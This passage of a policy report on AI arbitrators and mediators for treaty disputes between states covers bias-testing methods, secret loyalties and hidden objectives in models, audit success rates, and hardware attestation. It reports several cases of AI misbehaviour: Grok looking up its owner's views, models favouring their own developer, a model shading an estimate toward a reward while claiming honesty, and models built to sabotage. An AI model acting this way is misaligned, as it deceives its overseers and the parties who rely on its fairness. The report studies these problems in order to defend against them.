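For a shift from 50% to 60%, this gives 194, or about 200. For a shift from 50% to 52%, which is one-fifth as large, it gives about 4,900, or roughly 25 times as many.

These figures count only the pairs in which the result changed, because the others don't show which state the arbitrator favours. If the result changes in 15% of pairs, getting 200 changed results takes about 1,330 pairs, and getting 4,900 takes about 32,700. With two decisions per pair at a dollar each, the larger test would cost about $65,000, which is very little for two states.

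Matching the cases greatly reduces the number needed. To detect that State A wins 52% of all decisions, a tester would need about 4,900 unmatched cases, and the two states' cases would have to be equally strong on average. If the decision changes in 15% of matched pairs, about 720 pairs would be enough. The pairs have to come from different disputes, because running ten disputes a hundred times each mostly shows how the arbitrator handles those ten.

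A small test that finds no bias is weak reassurance. If 200 changed results split evenly between the two sides, the true share favoring one side could still plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 57%. The tester should report this range, and the states should agree beforehand on the largest bias they would tolerate.

The result also applies only to the version tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing an AI judge can shift its scores, change how it ranks cases, or make it worse at telling them apart. A correction for the old version may therefore fail on the new one.

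### Why real treaty disputes are not enough

If the treaty produces two disputes a year, collecting 200 awards would take a century, and 4,900 would take 2,450 years. If State B won the first five cases, that would be weak evidence of bias, since five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 6% of the time. Even a longer run might only mean that State A broke the treaty more often. States also settle some disputes and choose which others to bring, so a fair arbitrator needn't produce an even split.

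Simulated cases provide a large enough sample to test for bias, and they let the tester control the facts. Each state could write half of the cases and keep them secret from the operator until the test, so that nobody can tune the model to them.

Simulated cases can't show how the platform copes with forged records, a leak or pressure on its staff. They may also be unusual or simpler than real disputes. In *Judge AI* (2026), researchers had a model decide one simulated war-crimes appeal, and they question whether that case is typical of what judges hear. A model built to hide a loyalty might also behave well in anything that looks like a test.

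A party swap also fails to detect bias towards accusers or the accused. A strict burden of proof, like the one that helped the company in the Kleros experiment, hurts whichever state brings the complaint, so swapping the names would not change the result. But the strict burden still puts State A at a disadvantage if it expects to bring most of the complaints. The tester should therefore also report how often accusers win, and lawyers from both states should read a sample of the decisions.

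### Order, language and better lawyers

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the order of submissions matters. They took 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. AI models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 AI judges decided the cases. (Many of the 20 were the same model with different settings.)

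Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The range was 11% to 18% for the large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1). The cases were designed to be hard, so the winner would probably change less often in ordinary disputes.

The 58% came from GPT-5-nano, a small model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The party listed first won 51% of its decisions, so checking win rates by position would not have revealed a problem. Eight of the other judges had a significant preference, three for the party listed first and five for the one listed second. A simple precaution against both problems is to decide every case in both orders and send it to a human if the results differ.

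The AI judges also favoured better advocates. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, and the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time on average. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to 91% of the time. Some of this is proper, since a judge ought to respond to good arguments, but it helps whichever state has the better delegate. A party-swap test that keeps the arguments fixed won't detect this effect. The tester can measure it by having a strong and a weak advocate argue each side in turn.

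Language can also affect an AI model's decisions. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tested four models on choosing between pairs of answers, first in English and then in Chinese or a mixture of languages. Changing the language reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of the choices, and all four models were most accurate in English. The tasks were general rather than legal. Still, if a treaty has official texts in two languages, the arbitrator should decide each case in both.

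AI judges ignore some irrelevant details. According to *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the model in the war-crimes appeal followed precedent consistently and wasn't swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which made it more formalistic than human judges. The tester has to find out which details affect a particular model.

### Models' leanings between states

Nobody seems to have published a party-swap test of an AI arbitrator in treaty disputes. The closest evidence comes from studies that ask models to take sides between countries.

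For *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) wrote 79 short descriptions of conflicts, with blanks for the countries' names. In one of them, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. They filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries, in both orders and in English, French and Chinese, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less. Their main analysis used the 31 conflicts in which the answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

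They tested seven small models before and after post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. In six of the seven models, post-training moved the answers in the direction expected from the developer's home country or region. That count could easily be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also considers the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and another Chinese model moved slightly against China.

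Three of their follow-up results bear on how to test an arbitrator:

- **Telling the model to be neutral wasn't enough.** On the question of who acted more justifiably, the instruction reduced Qwen's odds in favour of China from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1.
- **Hiding the names may not be enough either.** With invented countries, Qwen's favourite was "Zhaodong" and its least favourite was "Bretherland". Labels such as "Party 1" are safer, though the facts of a case may still reveal which state is which.
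- **Reasoning changed the results.** When the models had to explain themselves briefly before answering, Qwen picked China about as often as the other country. But Google's Gemma and another Chinese model, GLM, leaned more strongly against China than before. An arbitrator gives reasons, so the tester should examine complete decisions, not one-word answers.

The evidence on language is mixed. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the models each political statement and its reverse, so that any tendency to agree with everything would cancel out. All 11 models, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English. The developer's country, the language and the topic mattered about equally. Bladon and Bent found a shift towards China in only five of their seven models, and it wasn't significantly larger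 than the shift in the same models before post-training. Their clearest language effect was in Mistral, a French model, which disfavoured France in English and slightly favoured it in French. But Mistral seldom gave a usable answer in English, so that comparison is unreliable.

A developer's nationality does not reliably predict a model's bias. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek each reflected their home country's views on 50 questions. But in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* by Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), the Russian model GigaChat preferred the American account of disputes between the United States and China 71% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did so 81% of the time, and 83% when instructed to be unbiased. These percentages are based on only 14 historical events. Models can also show bias in the advice they give different countries. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions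 (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

Salnikov and colleagues also attached each country's name to the other country's account. Llama 4 Maverick then rejected both accounts of the US–China disputes 76% of the time, up from 26% with the correct names, perhaps because the events no longer made sense. Swapping the names therefore works best with invented disputes in which either state could have done what the other did.

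Most of these models are small or old, and none of the studies tested them on applying a treaty to evidence, so State A can't infer from the results how a current model would rule. But the results show that the test has to use the real states, the official languages, and the exact model and instructions that the platform will run.

### Human reviewers and the stronger party

If a person reviews the AI's draft, as at the AAA, bias tests should cover the person and the AI together. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied people who judged real disputes between consumers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Half of the 50 participants worked alone and half received advice labelled as AI-generated. Each made 70 judgements on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer.

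The researchers took 100 disputes and made altered versions, each with one added cue, such as a threat or a mention of the platform's rules. They compared judgements of the altered and original versions. The table gives the significant shifts, which were all towards the merchant. Each figure is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

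| Cue | People alone | People with "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the platform's rules | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Threatening a penalty | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Offering or demanding compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Using expert language | 0.24 | Not significant |
| Adding length | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Citing an outside source | Not significant | 0.31 |

Participants favoured the stronger party with or without the AI's advice. The advice weakened some cues, but it roughly doubled the effect of citing rules and made participants give weight to links that led nowhere. One participant assumed that the AI had checked the citations. Mentions of rules, threats and compensation helped the merchant on average, even when they came from the consumer. Participants tended to see a merchant's threat as official and a consumer's as emotional.

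There are several reasons for caution:

- No AI took part. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, using the verdicts and reasons of the platform's volunteer moderators, so the experiment measures how people respond to the label "AI".
- Some of the shifts may be reasonable. A merchant who offers compensation has arguably behaved better than one who doesn't.
- With ten cues and two groups, one false alarm at the 5% level would be normal. The threat result with advice (p = 0.047) is the most doubtful.
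- Two test statistics in the group with advice, for rules and outside sources, are both given as 4.375 and don't match their effect sizes. The same number appears, correctly, for threats among people working alone, so it is probably a copying error. Going by that number, the effect of citing rules would be 0.45 instead of 0.52.

The participants were also ordinary users in one country, not trained arbitrators. But the method suits an arbitration platform. A tester could add a confidently worded citation of the treaty to one state's submission, then to the other's, and compare how much each citation sways the reviewers.

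### Testing how a mediator divides the gains

A mediator makes no awards, so the tester can't count wins. Operators may instead point to how many proposals the parties accept or how satisfied they are. Both can be high even when the mediator is biased.

Suppose State A and State B each value having no deal at 30 points, and three deals are possible:

| Deal (State A, State B) | Gains over no deal | Total gain | Product of gains |
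|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 40) | 40 and 10 | 50 | 400 |
| (55, 55) | 25 and 25 | 50 | 625 |
| (40, 70) | 10 and 40 | 50 | 400 |

Both states do better under any of these deals than with no deal. A mediator that always proposes the first deal gives State A 80% of the gains, and neither state has a reason to refuse. State B may be pleased with its 10 points, because it never sees the deal that would have given it 25. Checking the total gain wouldn't reveal the bias either, since it is 50 in every case.

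The product of the gains does separate the deals. The economist John Nash proposed it in 1950 as a way to pick a reasonable bargain. One advantage is that the two states' points don't have to be comparable. If State B doubled all its points, every product would double and the middle deal would still come first.

The benchmark assumes that the points measure how strongly each state prefers one deal to another, including its attitude to risk, not just the order of its preferences. It also assumes that the two states have equal claims, so it ignores need and past wrongs. And it takes the no-deal outcome as given. If State A could get 50 points without a deal, the products for the first two deals would be 200 and 125, and State A would reject the third. The lopsided deal would then score highest. The benchmark therefore rewards a state for having a good alternative and gives it a reason to exaggerate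 how good it is. A platform that has chosen a different standard of neutrality should test against that standard.

Simulated parties avoid the problem of exaggeration because the tester assigns their points and knows every possible deal. The tester runs each negotiation twice, swapping the states' names the second time, and compares State A's share of the gains in one role with State B's share in the same role. If the names don't affect the mediator, the difference should average zero.

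If these differences have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the tester would need about 126 pairs to detect an average lean of 5 points, and about 785 to detect a lean of 2 points, at the same 5% significance and 80% power. The tester should also record how often talks fail, how far the proposals fall short of the best available product, and whether the mediator presses one side harder for concessions.

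### What evaluations of AI mediators measure

Published evaluations mostly measure whether a mediator is helpful. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulates negotiations among several parties in six scenarios from Harvard Law School's training materials. Its five measures are the change in consensus, progress on each topic, how soon the mediator responds after consensus drops, whether consensus improves faster after the mediator speaks, and how well the mediator addresses problems such as anger or misunderstanding.

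None of these measures shows who gained. Consensus can rise because everyone moved or because one party gave in. The simulated parties also had only rankings of their options, so nobody could calculate their gains without adding how strongly each party preferred one option to another.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. Among competitive parties, consensus rose by 10.65 percentage points with the more sophisticated mediator and 6.83 with none. Among parties who avoided conflict, it rose by 13.25 points with that mediator and 17.49 with none. Another AI model scored how intelligent each intervention was, and these scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether consensus then improved.

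*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) relied mainly on participants' self-reports. An AI or a professional mediator helped 38 students prepare for a dispute with imaginary roommates. Trust rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. But 36.6% of the AI's messages were affirming, compared with 18.9% of the humans' messages. Revised instructions later cut the AI's share to 16.8%. On average, students who talked to the AI came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human came to rate them as less important. The AI may have gained students' trust while making them less flexible. The study involved one party at a time and no actual negotiation, so there were no gains to divide.

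Hale and Gratch came closest to testing how an AI mediator affects the split between the parties, because they recorded the points the buyer and seller each received. In disputes with more room for mutual gain, sellers did significantly better with an AI mediator than with a human one (p = 0.04). The buyers' improvement was smaller and not significant (p = 0.16). This doesn't show that the AI favoured sellers, because they didn't test whether the two effects differed. The human mediators earned a larger bonus for a larger joint gain, however it was split.

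They could use the same data to compare each side's share of the gains across the three conditions. But the seller was always a person and the buyer was always an AI with the same priorities, so an uneven split could be due to the bargainers rather than the mediator. A proper test would have people play both roles, swap the two sides' priorities, and include many more disputes. The experiment had 50 to 59 disputes per condition. Talks failed 47% of the time with AI mediators and 58% with human ones, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 340 disputes per condition.

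## Looking for hidden influence and checking which model ran

Bias tests can show that an AI arbitrator favours State A, but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the operator wrote slanted instructions, the states can correct them, but they should stop using the model if somebody trained a secret loyalty into it. The model may also have an aim that nobody intended and its developer doesn't know about.

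The states also need proof that the model they examined is the one handling their case. Otherwise the operator could submit a fair model for testing and run a different one.

### Instructions, secret loyalties and unintended aims

Instructions are the easiest of these influences to change and to check. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk wasn't involved, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users could find the line because xAI let them read Grok's instructions.

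When an AI's instructions are public, outsiders can also measure how changing them affects its answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under instructions xAI had used at different times. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer under the May instructions but answered under those of July 6, which told it to be "politically incorrect". If a treaty arbitrator leans towards State A under both its old and its new instructions, the lean probably comes from the model.

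*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the developer. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists states, insiders and misaligned AI systems among those who might tamper with a model. According to the paper, a state caught tampering would probably face diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions, but these may seem minor compared with an advantage in an arms control treaty.

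Secrecy is the main problem here, since parties can refuse or discount a model they know is partial. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses "secret loyalties" only for those that somebody caused on purpose. But a model can also favour its owner without anyone having planned it, which is no better for the losing party.

### How Grok 4 looked up its owner's views

In *Grok* (2025), Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, describes asking the newly released Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject. It wrote in its visible reasoning that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and then answered "Israel".

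The behaviour wasn't consistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok also searched for Musk's views on abortion and US immigration, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango.

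The instructions that Willison obtained told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, and didn't mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so it looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

xAI responded within days. By July 13, 2025, it had written that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. On July 15 it gave much the same explanation as Willison. It also added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

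Reading the instructions would not have revealed the problem, but the record of searches did. The cause was still unclear from the record, since a deliberate loyalty could have produced the same searches. And a model that had already learned its owner's views in training wouldn't need to look them up. For a treaty arbitrator, the states should keep a full log of every source the model consults and block access to anything outside the agreed evidence. Blocking access removes one route for the owner's influence, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

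### Models that favour their own developer

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) looked for a more general form of this problem. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts, and scored how favourable the responses were. They published their plan for the experiment in advance. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own company than other models were (p < 0.00001). They found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

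The effects were modest. xAI scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no partiality and 1 means total favouritism towards the model's own company and total hostility to the others. A user would be unlikely to notice a bias this small in ordinary conversation. Finke and Casper don't know whether the developers intended it.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, ran an experiment closer to arbitration. They asked AI coding agents to grade written answers that were labelled as coming from different models, although one model had written them all. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The agents mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected their grades.

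A model's visible reasoning may not reveal such influences either. In another of their tests, a user asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while repeatedly saying its estimate was honest. Alibaba's Qwen models were more open about aiming for the donation. An AI arbitrator's written reasons are therefore weak evidence of what decided the case.

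The two papers found different results for OpenAI's models. The models treated OpenAI more leniently in the news experiment, but showed no favouritism when Betley and colleagues asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned an investment in a particular AI company. In the same test, Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic. Favouritism apparently depends on the task, so a platform has to test for it in its own kind of dispute. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which makes comparisons between companies unreliable, and the effects they found were often small.

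On an arbitration platform, the tester should therefore include the model's developer and that developer's competitors among the names in the party-swap tests. The platform should also remove any sign of which AI model helped write a submission, because an arbitrator might favour a delegate from its own developer.

### What auditors can find with different kinds of access

An audit for hidden aims differs from a bias test because the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. The states can give their auditors increasing amounts of access:

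| Access | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Putting many varied cases and questions to the model | Nobody can try every situation |
| Instructions and logs | Reading what the operator told the model and what it consulted | An aim may leave no trace in them |
| Training data | Searching for material that promotes one actor's interests | The record has to be complete |
| Model internals | Looking for signs of a hidden aim in the model's calculations | The signs are hard to interpret |

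Kwon and colleagues warn that tests that check only a model's answers can miss a narrow loyalty. However, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) guesses that such tests would probably catch one in current models.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective: to do whatever it believed the automated scoring system used in its training would reward, including behavior the system rewarded by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model, and it failed. Because only one team lacked that access, skill or luck could also explain the difference.

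Anthropic's later paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave an AI auditor the same challenge as the human teams, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals. A single auditor found the objective 13% of the time. Its main weakness was sticking to an early theory, and pooling the findings of many auditors raised the success rate to 42%. The auditors needed both the data search and the internal tools to succeed. But Anthropic had also used this challenge while developing the auditor, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

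*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of models, with 56 built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. Adding the best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the models' internals did worse than the best tools that used only outputs, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3% by producing false leads.

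More access helps only if the auditor can use it, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier findings. The AI auditor in AuditBench, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to turn a useful clue into the right theory. It also had no tool for searching training data. The scoring was generous, since the auditor could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had built the audited model, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

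Adding a human reviewer can make an AI audit much more accurate. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe a blind test at Anthropic with three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that didn't. A researcher working with an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. On its own, the AI auditor clearly exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but this got lost when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

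Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, so they were easier to catch than a secretly loyal model might be. The sample was also tiny. Catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 30%, and two correct clearances are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

Forethought recommends that developers audit the finished model, prevent anyone from swapping it for another, and keep a tamper-proof record of all its training data. In January 2026 it suspected that frontier developers were doing only the audits. An operator choosing a model for two rival states should ask for all three. The training record is the hardest to add later, because a developer can't reliably reconstruct what data a model was trained on.

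### What a clean audit is worth

A clean audit should make the states more confident in a model, but how much depends on three numbers: how likely a secret loyalty was to begin with, how often the audit detects one, and how often it raises a false alarm. As an illustration, suppose that 2% of candidate models have a secret loyalty, and that the audit detects 60% of these and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 models, the results would be:

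| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No secret loyalty | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Of the 9,390 models with a clean result, 80 are disloyal, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is disloyal from 2% to about 0.9%. Of the 610 models that trigger an alarm, 120 are disloyal, so an alarm raises the probability to about 20%.

These inputs are not estimates for any real model. The 60% detection rate is close to the best result in AuditBench, but every model in that benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms. If the audit detected only 20% of loyalties, a clean result would lower the probability from 2% to 1.7%. A clean result would lower it to 0.1% only if the audit detected about 95% of loyalties.

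The starting probability matters just as much. If the model comes from a company in State A, State B might reasonably start with a 20% probability that the model has a secret loyalty. A clean audit would lower that to 9.5%, which is probably still too high for a treaty about AI training. State A, starting at 2%, could consider the matter settled by the same audit.

A second clean audit would lower the 0.9% to about 0.4% if the two audits' mistakes were independent, but auditors who use the same methods may make the same mistakes, as panels of models do. Each state should therefore appoint its own auditor, and the auditors should work separately before they compare findings.

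The states should also agree beforehand on what to do after an alarm. Four out of five alarms in this example are false, so rejecting every flagged model would discard many good ones. It would also let a state easily block a model by hiring an oversensitive auditor. A better rule is to suspend the model while both auditors examine the specific evidence, and have human arbitrators take over any urgent case.

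### Confirming the model while keeping secrets from the operator

Even a perfect audit is useless if the operator runs a different model from the one audited. In mediation, the states also want to hide their reservation values from the operator. A trusted execution environment can help with both problems. It is protected hardware that keeps a program and its data where the machine's owner can't read or alter them through ordinary software. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, note that the major cloud providers already offer such hardware, and that it is powerful enough to run large models.

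The procedure could work like this:

1. **Agree on the system.** The states choose the model's weights, the instructions, the surrounding software, and limits on what may go in and come out.
2. **Publish a fingerprint.** A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single number in the file changes the string. Each state calculates the hash from its own copy of the weights and checks that the results match.
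3. **Load the system.** The operator starts the agreed software inside the protected hardware. The software checks the hashes of the weights and instructions and refuses to run if either is wrong.
4. **Request an attestation.** Each state sends the hardware a new random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hash of the software. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
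5. **Check the signature.** The states verify it with the chip maker's public key. The report should also cover the key that they will use to encrypt their secrets, or the operator could substitute its own key and read everything.
6. **Send the secrets.** Each state encrypts its submission so that only the software inside the hardware can open it.
7. **Sign the log.** The hardware signs a record of the hashes of the weights, instructions, inputs and output. Each state checks that the record contains its own submission and keeps a copy.

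A hash in the log doesn't hide a submission that is easy to guess. If State A's submission is a number between 1 and 1,000, State B can hash all 1,000 numbers and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to each submission before hashing prevents this.

The platform should also keep an encrypted transcript that opens only with keys from both states, or from one state and the outside authority that hears challenges. The hashes would prove which files the platform used but not what the model did with them, so without a transcript nobody could investigate a later complaint that the mediator had leaked or distorted something.

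Arbitration can often use a simpler check. If both states have seen all the evidence and have a copy of the model, each can run the case again and compare the results. Even without tampering, two runs can differ slightly because of rounding, but *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to allow for this. Within 300 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly used a heavily compressed version of the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that such methods require the model's weights, the full input and the random seed. They therefore don't suit mediation, where each state's input is secret.

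A platform that won't release its weights could still allow spot checks. In a system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records hashes of the model's intermediate calculations, and the client picks a part to recompute inside protected hardware. A substituted model would produce values that don't match. Matching values show that the provider used the model it promised, but the client still can't examine that model for bias.

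### Cryptography, trusted models and NDAI agreements

Cryptography offers stronger guarantees in principle. In secure multi-party computation, several parties jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs to one another or to an operator. This security depends on mathematical assumptions, and sometimes on the parties not colluding, rather than on a chip being secure.

Cryptographic methods for running language models privately are slow, taking hundreds of seconds per token according to Duddu and He. At 200 seconds per token, a 1,000-token proposal would take more than two days. A mediator that first wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning would need about 230 days.

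Zero-knowledge proofs let an operator prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer, but the operator still sees the inputs. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model took to process the input. That system also proved the output of a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, and the real model's output can differ.

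Cryptography is practical for simple questions. Before talks begin, State A and State B could use it to find out whether the highest cap one would accept is at least as high as the lowest the other would accept. They would learn only yes or no. This comparison doesn't require an AI model, but it can't be used for tasks such as drafting an inspection clause.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a trusted AI model as the confidential intermediary for such open-ended tasks. The parties agree on the model, its prompt and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model keeps no memory between uses and can communicate only through the agreed channels. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business handles private data safely. The model reads the business's code and database and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

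State A and State B could use the same idea for inspections. A model would read State B's computing logs and report only whether any training run exceeded the cap. State B could keep its research secret, and State A would get an answer without relying on State B's word.

Restricting the output to one word doesn't make the system safe if a party can ask many questions. Ten yes-or-no answers can single out one number from 1,024, because each answer can halve the remaining range. The states should agree on which questions are allowed and how often each state may ask them.

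A mediator's proposals reveal information too. If a mediator always proposes the midpoint between the two sides' limits, a seller with a limit of $40 who receives a proposal of $50 can work out that the buyer's limit is $60. Protected hardware can't prevent this, because the seller infers the limit from the proposal itself. The mediator could reveal less by adding randomness or choosing from a short list of standard terms, but its proposals would then divide the gains less precisely.

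Duddu and He built a working version of a similar system and found that running a model inside protected hardware didn't stop its outputs from revealing secrets. They therefore trained the model to resist repeating sensitive details and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious outputs. They report negligible leakage in their tests, and that performance on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points. The sensitive details in these tests were things like names and places, which a monitor can recognise more easily than a reservation value implied by a series of offers.

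*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) puts two opposing delegates, rather than a mediator, inside the hardware. Its example is an inventor who can't sell an idea without explaining it, but fears that a buyer who hears the explanation will use the idea without paying. The inventor's delegate reveals the idea to the buyer's delegate inside the protected environment, and the two bargain. The system releases the idea and the payment together if they agree, and deletes the session if they don't.

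In the model, the buyer's and inventor's delegates split the gains from a sale equally. If the idea is worth $100 to the buyer and the inventor could make $40 without a sale, the gain is $60, so a price of $70 leaves each side $30 better off. To limit the damage from a delegate's mistakes, the buyer sets a maximum budget and the inventor's delegate can reject a low offer.

Stephenson and colleagues recognise that someone may break into the hardware if a secret is valuable enough. They suggest dividing the secret among several hardware providers, so that at least *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If a breach by each provider has a probability *p* of detection and each would pay a penalty *C*, they calculate that the arrangement can protect a secret worth up to

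*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 50% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, one provider could protect a secret worth $10 million, and three could protect one worth $210 million. This assumes that detecting any one provider exposes them all. An earlier line in the derivation instead uses the chance that all of them are detected, which would lower the limit for three providers to $4.3 million. The $210 million figure fits the idea of shared exposure better, but it also assumes that each provider's chance of detection is independent of the others'.

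The calculation is more reassuring for companies than for states. A $10 million penalty may deter a company, but it probably wouldn't deter an intelligence service that could learn a rival's position on AI training. Several providers in one country could also receive the same secret order, so using more than one wouldn't by itself protect the other state.

### What attestation cannot show

A valid attestation shows that the approved software ran on genuine hardware, but not that the model is fair. If the approved model has a secret loyalty, attestation only ensures that it runs with that loyalty intact. The states therefore need to complete the bias tests and audits before they publish the fingerprint, and repeat them whenever the fingerprint changes.

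It also can't show that the inputs are true. State B could submit forged computing logs, and the hardware would still sign a record of them. Reliable inspection needs evidence that State B doesn't control, or meters that both states have checked, installed on the computers.

Attestation also moves trust from the operator to the hardware maker. The maker's signing keys and internal software have to be secure, and the maker has to be honest. If an intelligence agency secretly controlled the company, as in the Crypto AG case, it could sign false reports or add a backdoor to read the secrets. Outsiders may also get at the secrets without the maker's help, for example by measuring a chip's timing or power use. Duddu and He exclude such attacks from their security guarantees.

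Running the mediator on chips from two makers would let the states compare the outputs, so that one dishonest maker couldn't change the result unnoticed. But each machine would hold both states' secrets, so a spy could get them by breaking into either one. Duplication therefore makes more sense for an arbitrator, whose evidence both sides have already seen, than for a mediator.

Shumailov and colleagues describe a more direct check as a thought experiment. The parties put an agreed model on a dedicated chip, compare X-ray images of the chip with its blueprints, and run it inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals. Two states negotiating limits on AI might consider something similar, with inspectors from both sides guarding the machine and choosing chips at random for destructive testing. The states would still need a supplier that neither could secretly control or cut off.

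## Judging whether a dominant platform has become a chokepoint

A platform can pass every bias test and audit and still be dangerous if the parties can't do without it. A chokepoint is a service so hard to replace that whoever controls access to it can coerce its users. Size alone doesn't make a platform a chokepoint. If 90% of contracts name one AI arbitrator but any company could move to another within a week, threatening to cut a company off would have little effect. A much smaller platform could be a chokepoint for two states whose treaty names it as the only arbitrator.

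No AI mediator or arbitrator is close to being a chokepoint yet. The best evidence comes from a bank messaging network and an international court's office software, two older services that governments have used to apply pressure.

### Would one platform come to dominate?

A platform tends to become dominant mainly because both sides have to accept the same forum. Suppose 80% of companies accept only platform X and 20% accept only platform Y. When two companies meet at random, both accept X 64% of the time and both accept Y 4% of the time. The other 32% of pairs have no forum in common. X therefore gets 94% of the agreements between pairs that share a forum, well above its 80% share of companies. This gives companies on Y a good reason to join X.

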